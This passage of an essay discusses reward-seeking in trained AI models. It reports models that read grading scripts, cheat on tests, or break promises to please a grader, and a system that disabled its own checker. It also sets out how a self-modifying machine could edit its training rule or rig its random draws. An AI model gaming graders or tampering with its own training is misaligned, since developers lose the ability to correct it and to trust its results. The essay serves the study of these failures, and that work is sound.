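*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects less reassuring cases. The evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 often searched for the grading script and read it.

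Several groups have tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the exploit so that a model that uses it doesn't also learn to defy its developers. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere. Unlike decoupled approval and MONA, it doesn't try to stop training from rewarding the exploit.

### Do trained models want reward?

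All these results describe behaviour and do not show whether the models were pursuing reward. If Turner is right, the models may simply have learned habits that earned reward in training. The ordinary agent in the apple task fits this account, since it could have learned to carry blocks because doing so had earned reward.

If the grader began rewarding something else, a reward-seeking model that learned of the change would switch its behavior, while a model with good habits would presumably keep them. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to measure reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both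 copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

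The method seems to measure what it should. The researchers trained several copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the developer, and on short programming tasks the test correctly identified which one each copy had been trained to please. A version of the same model trained to cheat on tests also responded more to the grader than the original did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points against 33.

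This is the best evidence so far against the view that models just acquire useful habits, because the researchers changed only what the model believed and its behaviour changed accordingly. Højmark and colleagues also report evidence against that view from inside a model. When they suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

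There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The o3 versions had no safety training, the size of the trend varied from test to test, and both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early version more honest than it had been before. The test also doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. And breaking a promise to please a grader is not wireheading, because the model did what it thought the grader would reward without tampering with the grader.

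Turner's argument that training need not produce reward-seeking therefore stands, and the low rates of tampering are consistent with it. But it is no longer safe to assume that heavy training on automatically graded tasks won't produce reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is also hard to correct with more training, because as long as it predicts the grader accurately, it earns the same reward as a model that does what its developers intend.

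If training only builds habits, decoupling deals with the main cause of tampering by removing the reinforcement for it. But a model that already seeks reward, perhaps because of earlier training by another method, may still tamper as soon as it sees an opportunity, as Cohen and colleagues expect of advanced agents. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from its own training.

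### When the machine can edit its own training

Decoupled approval and MONA shape what training reinforces, so they work only if the training rule stays as the designers wrote it. Uesato and colleagues note that changing one line of their algorithm, so that the action judged is always the action taken, turns it into the standard one. A self-reprogramming machine could edit that line, or rig the random number generator so that the two randomly drawn actions always match. It could also lengthen MONA's horizon from one step to a hundred.

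A machine that really optimizes only for the current step has no reason to make such an edit, since the benefit would come later, and no reason to avoid it. The ignorant agents of 2016 were indifferent in the same way. But if the supervisor scores the edit at −1 and ordinary work at 1, training makes the edit less likely, and decoupling keeps the edit from improving its own score as long as the rule is in place.

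That is more protection than an indifferent agent has, but it requires a supervisor who recognises a harmful edit when asked about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine disabled its own checker with a change that looked like tidying up. Disapproval also makes an edit less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the edit at each step, it has about a 63% chance of making it within the first 10,000 steps. After the edit, the altered rule processes the supervisor's feedback, and tampering can reinforce itself again.

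Designers could run the training code on separate computers that the machine can't write to. Decoupling would then protect the feedback, but it would depend on this isolation to keep the machine from changing the code that implements it.
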